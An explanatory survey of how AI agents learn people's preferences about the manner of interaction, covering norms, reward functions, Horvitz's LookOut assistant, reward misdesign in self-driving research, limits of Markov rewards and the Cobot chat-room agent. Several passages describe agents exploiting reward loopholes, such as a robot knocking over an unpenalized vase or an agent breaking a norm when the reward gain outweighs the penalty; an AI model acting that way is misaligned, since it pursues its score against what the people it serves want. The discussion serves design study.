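# How agents learn people's preferences about the manner of interaction from simple feedback

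## What it means to have preferences about how an agent interacts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to complete a task. People care about the result, and they also care about the manner of interaction, which is how the agent behaves towards them while doing the task. Suppose a software assistant is arranging a meeting between its user and two colleagues. It does the task correctly, finding an hour that suits all three and reserving a room, but its manner of interaction is poor because it phones the user to confirm while the user is at a funeral.

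Much of what people like or dislike about machines is how they interact: when a reminder arrives, how close a delivery robot passes, how long a chat assistant talks before getting to the point, and whether it asks before acting. Most people notice immediately when a machine gets this wrong, but would struggle to write down the rule in advance, so since the 1990s researchers have tried to have agents learn these preferences from simple signals such as praise, ratings and corrections.

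### Result and manner

People care how others treat them even when they like the result. The economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argued in *Introducing Procedural Utility* that people value the "how" as well as the "what". They gave the example of university faculty members, who are often unhappy about a decision made without consulting them even when they entirely agree with it. Their evidence includes a 1993 study of litigants in arbitration, who could accept the award or reject it and go to trial. The size of the award relative to the sum demanded affected the litigants' choice, but whether they thought the procedure was fair affected it much more. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, later listed the way other people treat us as a source of well-being in its own right.

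This evidence concerns courts, employers and other people. Frey and colleagues explain it partly by arguing that fair treatment shows a person that the group respects them. A telephone call from software may not show this, though the disturbance in the chapel is still real.

An economist could count manner as one more outcome. Frey and colleagues accept that "outcome" can be defined this widely, but they note that in practice economic models count instrumental results, often money, and leave out the procedure. The same can easily happen in software. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The assistant's might give 10 to a meeting tomorrow morning, 6 to one in the late afternoon and 0 to no meeting at all. If "outcome" means the state of the calendar, then a silent booking and a booking with a call during the eulogy both score 10. A designer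 can describe outcomes more finely and subtract points for the call, but must then anticipate every occasion, such as a funeral, when a phone should stay quiet.

A reward function works at a smaller scale, scoring each step an agent takes. The agent's builders design it to maximize the total score. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write the function as r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. This can include manner. For example, the action "telephone" might score -20 in the state "user at a funeral" and 0 in the state "user at desk". Metz and colleagues warn that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by subjective and perhaps inconsistent standards.

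The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Telephone as soon as a slot opens" is a policy, and so is "hold the question until the present appointment ends, unless the slot will be gone by then". A method can learn either a reward function, which scores behavior, or a policy, which produces it.

Other researchers score a whole run of behavior, called a trajectory, at once. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person sees two routes to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. The robot learns something about rugs from that choice but nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it. Many preferences about manner are likewise between ways of reaching the same outcome, as with the user at the funeral, who would have had the same meeting either way.

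### When a preference is also a norm

Some preferences about manner are personal. The user may prefer text messages to calls, and nobody else need agree. The objection to telephoning a mourner is different because it concerns what is acceptable at a funeral, and the other mourners share it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) illustrates the distinction with coffee. Taking milk is a widespread preference, since many people do it without demanding that others do the same. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another. The paper defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it too.

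An interaction norm is a shared expectation about which manners are acceptable in a given setting. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) includes rules for how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk among its examples of norms, and notes that people, especially children, learn much of this without deliberate teaching.

Distance is also an example of a norm that nobody can state exactly. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) calls such norms implicit, because people agree on which cases are too close but no sentence in their language sets the standard. A designer writing rules for a robot's manners will therefore get little help from asking people what the rules are.

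Norms also depend heavily on the setting. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 percent of the answers applied to only one scene. They call this research initial, but it suggests that an agent can carry few norms from one setting to another. Norms differ in strength as well, from what people frown upon to what they forbid.

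People follow norms largely because of shared expectations. *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about what others do and what others think one ought to do. Without those expectations, they may no longer prefer to follow the rules. Norms are looser between friends and relatives. Leibo and colleagues observe that what is appropriate between them depends on the history of the particular people, and that one person can change it. An assistant with a single user is partly in that position. The user can tell it to call at any hour, even during a funeral, but cannot give permission on behalf of the other mourners.

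Scholars disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions, which are visible signs of disapproval after someone breaks the norm. Malle and colleagues consider sanctions common but not essential, since a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes observable sanctions in its definition and separates the norm from the agent's task. This narrower definition suits experiments because it guarantees the learner something to observe. The wider definition is probably more realistic, but it makes learning harder.

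### Learning norms instead of values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that machines may learn norms more easily than values, meaning what people ultimately want. He was concerned with catastrophes, but his reasoning also applies to manners. He divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He thought ordinary AI research would keep improving the first, and that disaster comes from a system that hasn't learned the second. People routinely learn what not to do: children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and cleaners know not to break the vases even if their contract doesn't mention it.

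On this view, values are harder to learn than norms because people cannot define their values well and may not know what they are. People can observe norms every day, and a researcher can check whether a system follows them. Shah claimed only that norms are easier to learn than a full account of human values. He did not say that learning norms is easier than other approaches to safety.

In the discussion that followed, a reader separated three features that the argument had bundled together:

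- Norms mostly say what not to do. There are exceptions, such as the duty to help an injured person in the street.
- They leave many acceptable policies instead of one best policy. The norm against telephoning mourners rules out the call, and leaves the assistant free to send a message afterwards, wait until evening or book the room without asking.
- They belong to groups. A driver who wants to arrive safely has to know which side of the road the others use, and may not care which side it is.

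The reader thought researchers could study these features separately. Shah agreed with the list but was more hopeful about work that addressed all of them together, because he expected them to interact.

Other readers found cases where following a norm works out badly. A robot that never enters a home uninvited will stay outside even when the home is on fire. A robot that stands still in a doorway is, in a sense, doing nothing, but it keeps people from getting out. Norms also change, and Shah conceded that a system with a fixed set of norms would very likely find ways around them. He hoped the norms could develop as fast as the world did.

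His own reservation was that norm following is not obviously an optimization problem. Most methods for training agents look for the policy with the highest score, whereas a norm only separates acceptable behavior from unacceptable behavior. A designer can turn the norm into a penalty, but the agent will still break the norm if it gains enough by doing so. If a call during the funeral loses 20 points and securing the meeting earns 50, an agent with no quieter way to secure the meeting will make the call. The designer can prevent this by forbidding the call outright and letting the agent maximize its score over the remaining options, but a person or a learning method still has to work out what to forbid.

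*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) goes much further and argues that norms cannot govern a system built on optimization at all, because the kind of training that produces chat assistants compresses accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into one number, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. A genuine norm, on this view, is a boundary that its holder will not trade away. Sarma also rejects lists of prohibitions, because no finite list covers every situation a norm covers. The point about lists seems right. The larger conclusion matters less here, because it concerns whether a machine can be bound by a norm as a person is, and the user at the funeral only needs the phone to stay silent.

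The preference for norms over values has found other defenders since. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*

 is the title of a 2024 paper that would hold an AI system to standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of to anyone's preferences. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield makes a related case in a talk, *Alignment is social* (2025): societies run on shared judgments that keep changing, and AI systems should be able to follow the changes.

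Language models have made part of the problem easier. In 2016 researchers worried about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a stray candy wrapper but not a stray cellphone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already has that knowledge, and that its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. An assistant built on such a model presumably already knows how to behave at a funeral. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) stresses, however, that norms are vast in number, change quickly and are often arbitrary. Training on old text therefore cannot supply the customs of a particular office or family, and the agent has to learn those from the people it interacts with.

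### What simple feedback can tell an agent

Jeon and colleagues offer a common way to read the signals that people give. They treat each one as a choice: the person picked this response out of several possible ones, and probably picked it because it fits what they want. The choice need not be perfect. In their model, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a number β stands for how reliably the person chooses. For two runs of behavior with rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is

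exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)).

If β is 1 and a quiet booking is worth two points more than a noisy one, the person picks the quiet one about 88% of the time. The agent observes the choice and infers which rewards would make it likely. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same method to ratings, among other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent can infer |
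|---|---|---|
| Praise and blame | Approves or disapproves of something the agent has just done | The behavior was better or worse than the person expected; blame alone does not show what would have been better |
| Rating | Gives one piece of behavior a number on a scale | Roughly how good it was, if the person uses the scale consistently |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two pieces of behavior | The chosen one has the higher reward; nothing about whatever the two have in common |
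| Demonstration | Carries out the task in the wanted way | This way is at least as good as the others open to the person |
| Correction | Changes what the agent is doing, for instance by pushing a robot's arm aside | The changed behavior is better than the original, and the change shows in which direction |
| Sanction | Frowns, rebukes, withdraws or refuses to cooperate after a breach | Something the agent or a bystander did is unacceptable here; often not which rule it broke |

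Praise, blame and ratings are evaluative feedback, which indicates how good or bad a piece of behavior was. People also give implicit feedback, reactions they don't intend as teaching, such as a frown, a pause or a changed plan. Implicit feedback takes no effort to give, but the agent has to guess more. If the user switches the telephone off, Jeon and colleagues would have the agent take into account that the user could have left it on. The agent still cannot tell whether the user objected to the hour, the ringing or the question. Demonstrations involve guesswork too, because the agent must assume which alternatives the person had, and a wrong assumption leads it to infer the wrong reward.

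Learning is harder when the preferences concern manner, for reasons that Malle and colleagues set out. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could see, so even many assistants behaving well at funerals would not visibly demonstrate what is prohibited. Common behavior is also ambiguous. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. An observer might infer this from how uniform the queue is and from the fact that everyone in it would rather be served immediately. Praise helps little, since people are rarely congratulated for waiting their turn. Disapproval is clearer, but an agent that relies on it learns a prohibition only when somebody breaks it, and Malle and colleagues did not want machines to learn norms by experimenting on the public. They recommended giving an agent an initial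 set of norms and letting it learn the rest.

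## Writing the preferences by hand: a calendar assistant and self-driving cars

Designers can write preferences about the manner of interaction into an agent, as numbers, before anyone uses it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described an early example from Microsoft called LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar at the right place and drafted an appointment for the user to correct or save.

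This spared users some clicking if they wanted an appointment, but otherwise it put a calendar on top of whatever they were reading. Horvitz counted poor timing and poor guesses about people's goals among the main problems with software agents. He wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler" who makes an occasional suggestion and withdraws when the user is busy.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

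After each message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or go ahead without asking. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

The user either wants to schedule or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or stays silent, so there are four outcomes if we leave questions aside for now. Below, A means that LookOut acts, G that the user wants to schedule, and ¬ means "not".

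| | User wants to schedule | User does not want to schedule |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| LookOut stays silent | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, then

expected utility of acting = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

expected utility of silence = p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G).

Only two differences matter for the choice. The benefit of a wanted intervention, b, is u(A, G) − u(¬A, G). The cost of an unwanted one, c, is u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Acting therefore beats silence by pb − (1 − p)c. The two options are equally good when pb = (1 − p)c, which gives the threshold

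p* = c / (c + b).

LookOut should act when p is above the threshold p* and stay silent when it is below. Suppose a user at their desk loses 6 points from an unwanted calendar and gains 4 from a wanted one, so the threshold is 6/(6+4), or 0.6. (Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but only the ratio of loss to gain affects the result.) If the user is presenting slides in a meeting, the loss might be 36 points, which raises the threshold to 36/(36+4), or 0.9. An email that is 75% likely to call for an appointment would bring up the calendar at the desk but not in the meeting.

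Horvitz described several ways context changes the threshold. An unwanted intervention is more disruptive when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, and less disruptive on a larger screen, where the calendar covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear. If that raises b from 4 to 9 while c stays at 6, the threshold falls to 0.4.

LookOut could also ask first. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but a wanted question is less useful than immediate action because the user has to answer it. Suppose that, compared with silence, a wanted question gains 3 points and an unwanted one loses 1. Asking then beats silence once the probability that the user wants to schedule passes 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Acting gains 1 point more than asking if the user wants to schedule and loses 5 points more if they don't,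 so it beats asking only above 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. LookOut would therefore stay silent below 25%, ask between 25% and 83%, and act above that. If an unwanted question lost 4.5 points or more and the values for acting stayed the same, asking would never be the best choice.

### Where LookOut's numbers came from

Horvitz's group estimated the probability p with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. LookOut could keep learning during use by storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

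The utilities came from people. LookOut had default values, which users could replace with their own, or they could skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold chosen this way still implies utilities. Users who tell the assistant to act only when the probability that they want help is above 90% are treating an unwanted intervention as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good.

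The timing of LookOut's help was partly learned. People need a moment to read an email before they want help with it, so Horvitz's group recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the scheduling service themselves. The pauses fit an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with length for short messages, then faster, then leveling off. LookOut used a default timing model from these studies, but it could also record its own user's pauses and fit a line made of several straight segments to them. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

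These pauses are implicit feedback, since the users were reading their email and not teaching anyone. They are also slightly indirect evidence, because they show when people were ready to open the calendar themselves, which may not be when they would welcome an offer from software.

The designers wrote plain rules for the remaining manners. After asking a question, LookOut waited longer for an answer if the user was more likely to want help, and longer still if it heard them say "hmm". If no answer came, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

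The strength of this approach is that people can inspect it. LookOut had only three options and one service to offer, so if it interrupted too often, a designer could check whether the classifier was overestimating p or someone had set c too low, and fix the faulty part. Horvitz reported no trial comparing how satisfied users were with LookOut and with a simpler assistant, so the paper is better evidence that the design was workable than that people liked it.

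The weakness of this approach is that too many numbers have to be written by hand. If the agent can also ask, each setting needs four numbers, a cost and a benefit for acting and the same for asking. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is concentrating, has a large screen or is in a hurry, produce eight settings and 32 numbers. Ten features produce 1,024 settings and 4,096 numbers for a single service.

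A designer can shorten the list by giving each feature a fixed penalty, for example 30 points for being in a meeting. But features interact. If the people in the meeting are trying to find a date for their next one, they want a calendar on the screen.

### Reward functions for driving

Driving involves many more settings than scheduling, and a car's manner affects more people. Passengers notice how hard it brakes, and cyclists how closely it passes. Some researchers train driving agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to raise its total reward. These researchers have to decide which factors the reward function should include and how much weight to give each one.

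Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications in which researchers wrote reward functions for self-driving cars by hand. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They also developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

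| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behavior that is only a hint about how to drive well | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Wrong ordering | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Risk tolerance | A higher score for driving than for staying parked, even with an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
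| Loopholes | Learned behavior that collects reward but defeats the purpose | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but not to the score | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The same harm counted twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusting the rewards until the agent behaves well | All 8 projects that described their design process |
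| Incomplete description | A paper that leaves out part of the reward function or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The ordering check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

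One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward at each step was

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo.

Here Δd is progress along the route in meters and Δv is the change in speed in kilometers per hour. Δc is the change in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues took to run from 0 for none to 1 for total. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the sidewalk and in the opposite lane. For a one-kilometer trip at 60 km/h, the totals are:

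- **Crash halfway:** 500 for distance, plus 3 for reaching 60 km/h, minus 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car, or about 501.
- **Staying parked:** 0.
- **Successful trip:** 1,000 for distance plus 3 for speed, or 1,003.

Under this function, destroying the car loses as many points as driving a fiftieth of a millimeter earns. A designer could correct the ordering by raising the penalty for total damage to more than 501 points, but that would only stop the car from setting out on a trip certain to end in a crash. To make the car also stay parked when it would crash on one trip in a thousand, the penalty would have to be about a million points, because the other 999 trips earn about that much in total.

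The risk check uses the same kind of threshold as LookOut, but it compares driving with staying parked instead of acting with staying silent. Knox and colleagues applied it to a 2018 reward function for crossing junctions, where they estimated a score of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for a successful crossing. A crash therefore scores 9.1 less than staying put, and a successful crossing scores 1.8 more. Driving scores better on average when the chance of success is above 9.1/(9.1 + 1.8), or about 0.83, so a car that crashed on 16 of every 100 attempts would score better than one that never moved. Under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash roughly every kilometer and still score at least as well as one that stayed parked. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States.

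These were research projects, and one of the nine concerned a racing video game, where ordinary road safety does not apply. Designers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An agent that loses a million points for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answered that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

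### Manners and hints

The check for unsafe shaping raises a problem with writing manners into a reward function. Standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcomes they want and let the agent work out how to achieve them. Many of the driving projects also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying in the center of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes. Designers often add such hints, known as reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if it gets no feedback until the end of a trip. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

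The textbook advice can include preferences about manner, because the manner may be one of the outcomes that people care about. Knox and colleagues included passenger experience among the things a proper driving reward should measure. They gave the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car stops safely, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the obstacle. A penalty for late braking would measure part of the passenger's experience, even if it prevented no accidents. For each term in the reward, a designer therefore has to ask whether people want the behavior for its own sake or only because it usually goes with good driving.

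The passenger's experience is hard to measure. Asking for a rating after every ride could annoy passengers, and people's reports of their own experience are somewhat biased. Knox and colleagues suggested tracking whether passengers use the service again, but admitted that "passenger experience" remains poorly defined.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second taxi for their own commutes.

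Designers also have to express the terms in a common unit before adding them up. Knox and colleagues proposed money, because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. For other outcomes, designers could estimate what people would pay. This might work for a smoother ride, but it could leave out people who aren't customers, such as a cyclist whom the car passes too closely.

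All eight teams that described their design process chose reward terms and weights, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. The resulting reward may suit only the roads and the learning algorithm used during the adjustments. Knox and colleagues considered the process legitimate when watching an agent changes a designer's understanding of good driving and the designer revises the reward to match.

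*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that many of these problems had persisted. It sorted the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the publications it reviewed added the terms together, and nine left comfort out entirely. None adapted its reward function to the driving context, such as the region, the weather or the type of road, and none had a way to relax one traffic rule when it conflicted with another. The main industry standard for comfort was little help because it measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine.

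Abouelazm and colleagues also warned that when a car loses points for every moment it waits, the penalty for waiting can outweigh safety. For example, the 2018 junction reward took away 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, so 200 seconds of waiting would lose the car as many points as a collision, although that project ended its runs well before then.

They thought Knox and colleagues' checks were useful but hard to do by hand for something as complicated as driving, and called for automatic ones. Some of the projects they reviewed learned the weights from recordings of expert drivers instead of choosing them. For future work, they recommended rulebooks, which rank rules by priority so nobody has to give each one a weight, and reward machines, which switch between several reward functions as the situation changes. Both still require someone to decide which rules and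 situations to include.

### What a reward function cannot express

A preference that is hard to write as a reward function may still have one, and whether it does is a mathematical question. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that any goal can be treated as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, but neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis itself.

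Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer who knows exactly what the agent should do in every state can express the goal with a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But a designer who could list all those actions would hardly need a reward function.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three broader kinds of task:

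- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set should score better than every policy outside it. Norms often have this form.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Some policies are better than others, but the designer need not rank every pair.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks whole runs of behavior, for instance by preferring a slow, courteous run to a quick, rude one.

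They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function scores each step using only the current state, the action and sometimes the next state, so earlier events don't affect the score unless the state includes a record of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a short proof that no Markovian reward function can express the task "always go in the same direction". In their example, a robot on a grid may go left all the time or up all the time, but may not mix the two. If both of these policies are optimal, then left and up must both be best actions in every square. A robot that goes left in one square and up in the next is then also taking a best action each time, so its zigzag policy is optimal too, and the reward function cannot rule it out.

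The same problem arises with a simple rule of politeness. German has a formal and an informal word for "you". Suppose a user is happy with either but finds it odd when an assistant switches between them. The assistant sends two messages, and the reward for each depends only on which message it is and which form it uses. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rewards for formal address in the first and second messages, and i₁ and i₂ the rewards for informal address.

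| First message | Second message | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | f₁ + f₂ | Yes |
| Informal | Informal | i₁ + i₂ | Yes |
| Formal | Informal | f₁ + i₂ | No |
| Informal | Formal | i₁ + f₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to f₁ + f₂ + i₁ + i₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones. If formal and informal messages each earn 3 points, all four conversations score 6. If the designer raises the reward for formal messages to 4, consistent formality scores 8, switching scores 7 and consistent informality scores 6, so switching beats consistent informality, which the user likes.

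A designer who needs only one acceptable manner can accept this result and have the assistant always write formally. The limit matters when the choice should stay open, perhaps because it should depend on some other consideration.

A more general answer is to add history to the state. If the state records whether the assistant has so far used the formal form, the informal form or neither, the reward function can subtract a point for each switch. Both consistent conversations then score 0 and both mixed ones score −1. The language models behind chat assistants take the conversation so far as input, so they already have this record within one conversation.

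The number of possible states grows with the amount of history each state must hold. Adding one fact with three possible values at most triples the number, but the designer has to know in advance which fact to keep. Keeping the full history removes that choice but produces far too many states to learn from. Twenty messages, each either formal or informal, have more than a million possible histories, and most of them will never appear in training. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Reward machines are a compromise, since they store a few chosen facts and change the reward accordingly.

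Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms for finite environments whose workings the designer knows. These algorithms either produce a suitable reward function or report that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. The designer of an assistant that may be used in any of several offices could face this problem.

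To see how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore also occurs outside contrived examples. How often it affects real preferences about manner is unknown, because people's preferences are not random sets of policies.

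### Trade-offs, limits and missing comparisons

Skalse and Abate also proved a result that bears on the difference between a penalty and a prohibition. Suppose an assistant has one reward for speed and another for leaving people undisturbed, and a designer ranks policies by some rule that combines the two. A single Markov reward function can reproduce that ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the two rewards. A weighted sum trades speed against interruptions at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in speed will always outweigh an interruption. The rule "be as fast as possible, provided that interruptions stay below a certain level" has no such rate, and apart from trivial cases no single Markov reward function can reproduce its ranking. The same is true of "avoid interruptions first, and consider speed only to break ties".

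This is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. For the tie-breaking rule in a small, finite environment, a large enough penalty for interruptions will still rank the right policy first, even if it misorders some of the policies below it. Skalse and Abate cared about the whole ranking because agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward function has to rank mediocre policies correctly too.

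They also considered rules about what remains possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". An assistant might have a similar rule that the user must always be able to cancel. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which the user can cancel and reward the assistant for staying in them, but the list may be wrong in any other environment. Specialized algorithms exist for some rules of each of these kinds, so the limits apply to one form of reward and not to machine learning as a whole.

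*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a different restriction. A reward function puts everything on one scale, so it cannot represent goals that people cannot compare. A user may have no answer to how many minutes of delay would justify phoning a mourner, but the reward function's weights will imply one anyway.

### Incomplete contracts

When an answer of this kind is missing, the person doesn't know what they want or has not yet formed a view. A designer may be in this position before watching an agent drive, and so may a passenger who finds out that they dislike late braking only when a car does it. This is a different problem from a preference that is hard to write down or one that a Markov reward cannot express.

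Of these problems, feedback helps most with preferences that are hard to write down, since a passenger who cannot state a rule for braking may easily recognize bad braking. Feedback does not by itself remove the limits on what a reward function can express because, as Skalse and Abate note, most methods for learning a reward from people also fit a single Markov reward function. When people don't yet know what they want, feedback records their present reaction, which may change as they see more.

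Employers face the same problems, yet they still hire people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. The ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognized that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Nobody can foresee every situation, and working out and drafting terms for the foreseeable ones takes more effort than it is worth. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to have a judge decide.

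Contracts that look complete usually have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faults in reward functions are likewise routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

Economists studying how to pay people under such contracts have found a result that applies directly to manners. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing students for tests and less on creative problem-solving. It can therefore be better to reward the measurable part weakly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Rewarding a car for arriving quickly without speeding or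 crashing is fairly easy, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. A car with a strong incentive to arrive quickly may become less considerate, so its designers may have to accept a slower car.

Their main argument concerns how people fill the gaps. They take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot earns points for moving boxes and loses none for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker who is paid by the box, under a contract with no written terms about vases, will walk around the vase. The worker knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, facing criticism or feeling ashamed.

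Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They think writing those norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even the rule about the vase has too many exceptions. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless it is sacred to those patients, who may then mind very much. A designer today can give a language model instructions in words instead of numbers, but those instructions will also have gaps.

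The goal is a machine that can work out what the people around it would consider acceptable, as the worker does. The comparison is weakest on motive. The worker avoids the vase partly from fear of the consequences. A robot that knew what people thought about vases would still need some reason, in its reward function or elsewhere in its design, to act on that knowledge.

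## Cobot: a chat-room agent trained by its users' rewards and punishments

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world where users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs to act. Typing "comfort buster", for example, shows everyone in the room that the user is comforting Buster. In September 1999, researchers, several of them at AT&T Labs, introduced a software agent called Cobot to LambdaMOO. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room with five to twenty people, where it recorded who did what to whom and answered questions about the resulting statistics.

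At first Cobot rarely spoke unless someone addressed it. In May 2000, as reported in *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let it speak unprompted and had it learn from the users what to say and when to keep quiet. LookOut's designers had written rules instead. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), a longer version of the Cobot paper, explains that rules for when each of Cobot's actions was appropriate would be inaccurate and might soon become outdated as users' tastes changed.

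### Nine actions and two verbs

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions.

| Type of action | Number | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Said nothing until the next choice |
| Topic starter | 4 | Proposed talking about sports or politics, or quoted a sentence from either section of the *Boston Globe* |
| Roll call | 2 | Started a word game popular in LambdaMOO, using a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation |
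| Social comment | 1 | Remarked on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet" |
| Introduction | 1 | Introduced two users it had not yet seen interact |

In a roll call, someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot made unprompted remarks only to be useful or entertaining company, so users judged them almost entirely on manner.

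The designers still adjusted by hand how often Cobot spoke, testing it in a private room with a few friendly users before the release. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, called this extremely important because users had little patience for unwanted messages from software. After this adjustment, Cobot could become quieter only by learning to choose silence.

Users trained Cobot with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", which sent it a positive or negative number. Cobot also counted some verbs that users already directed at it, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval, but gave them less weight because people often used them playfully or for other reasons.

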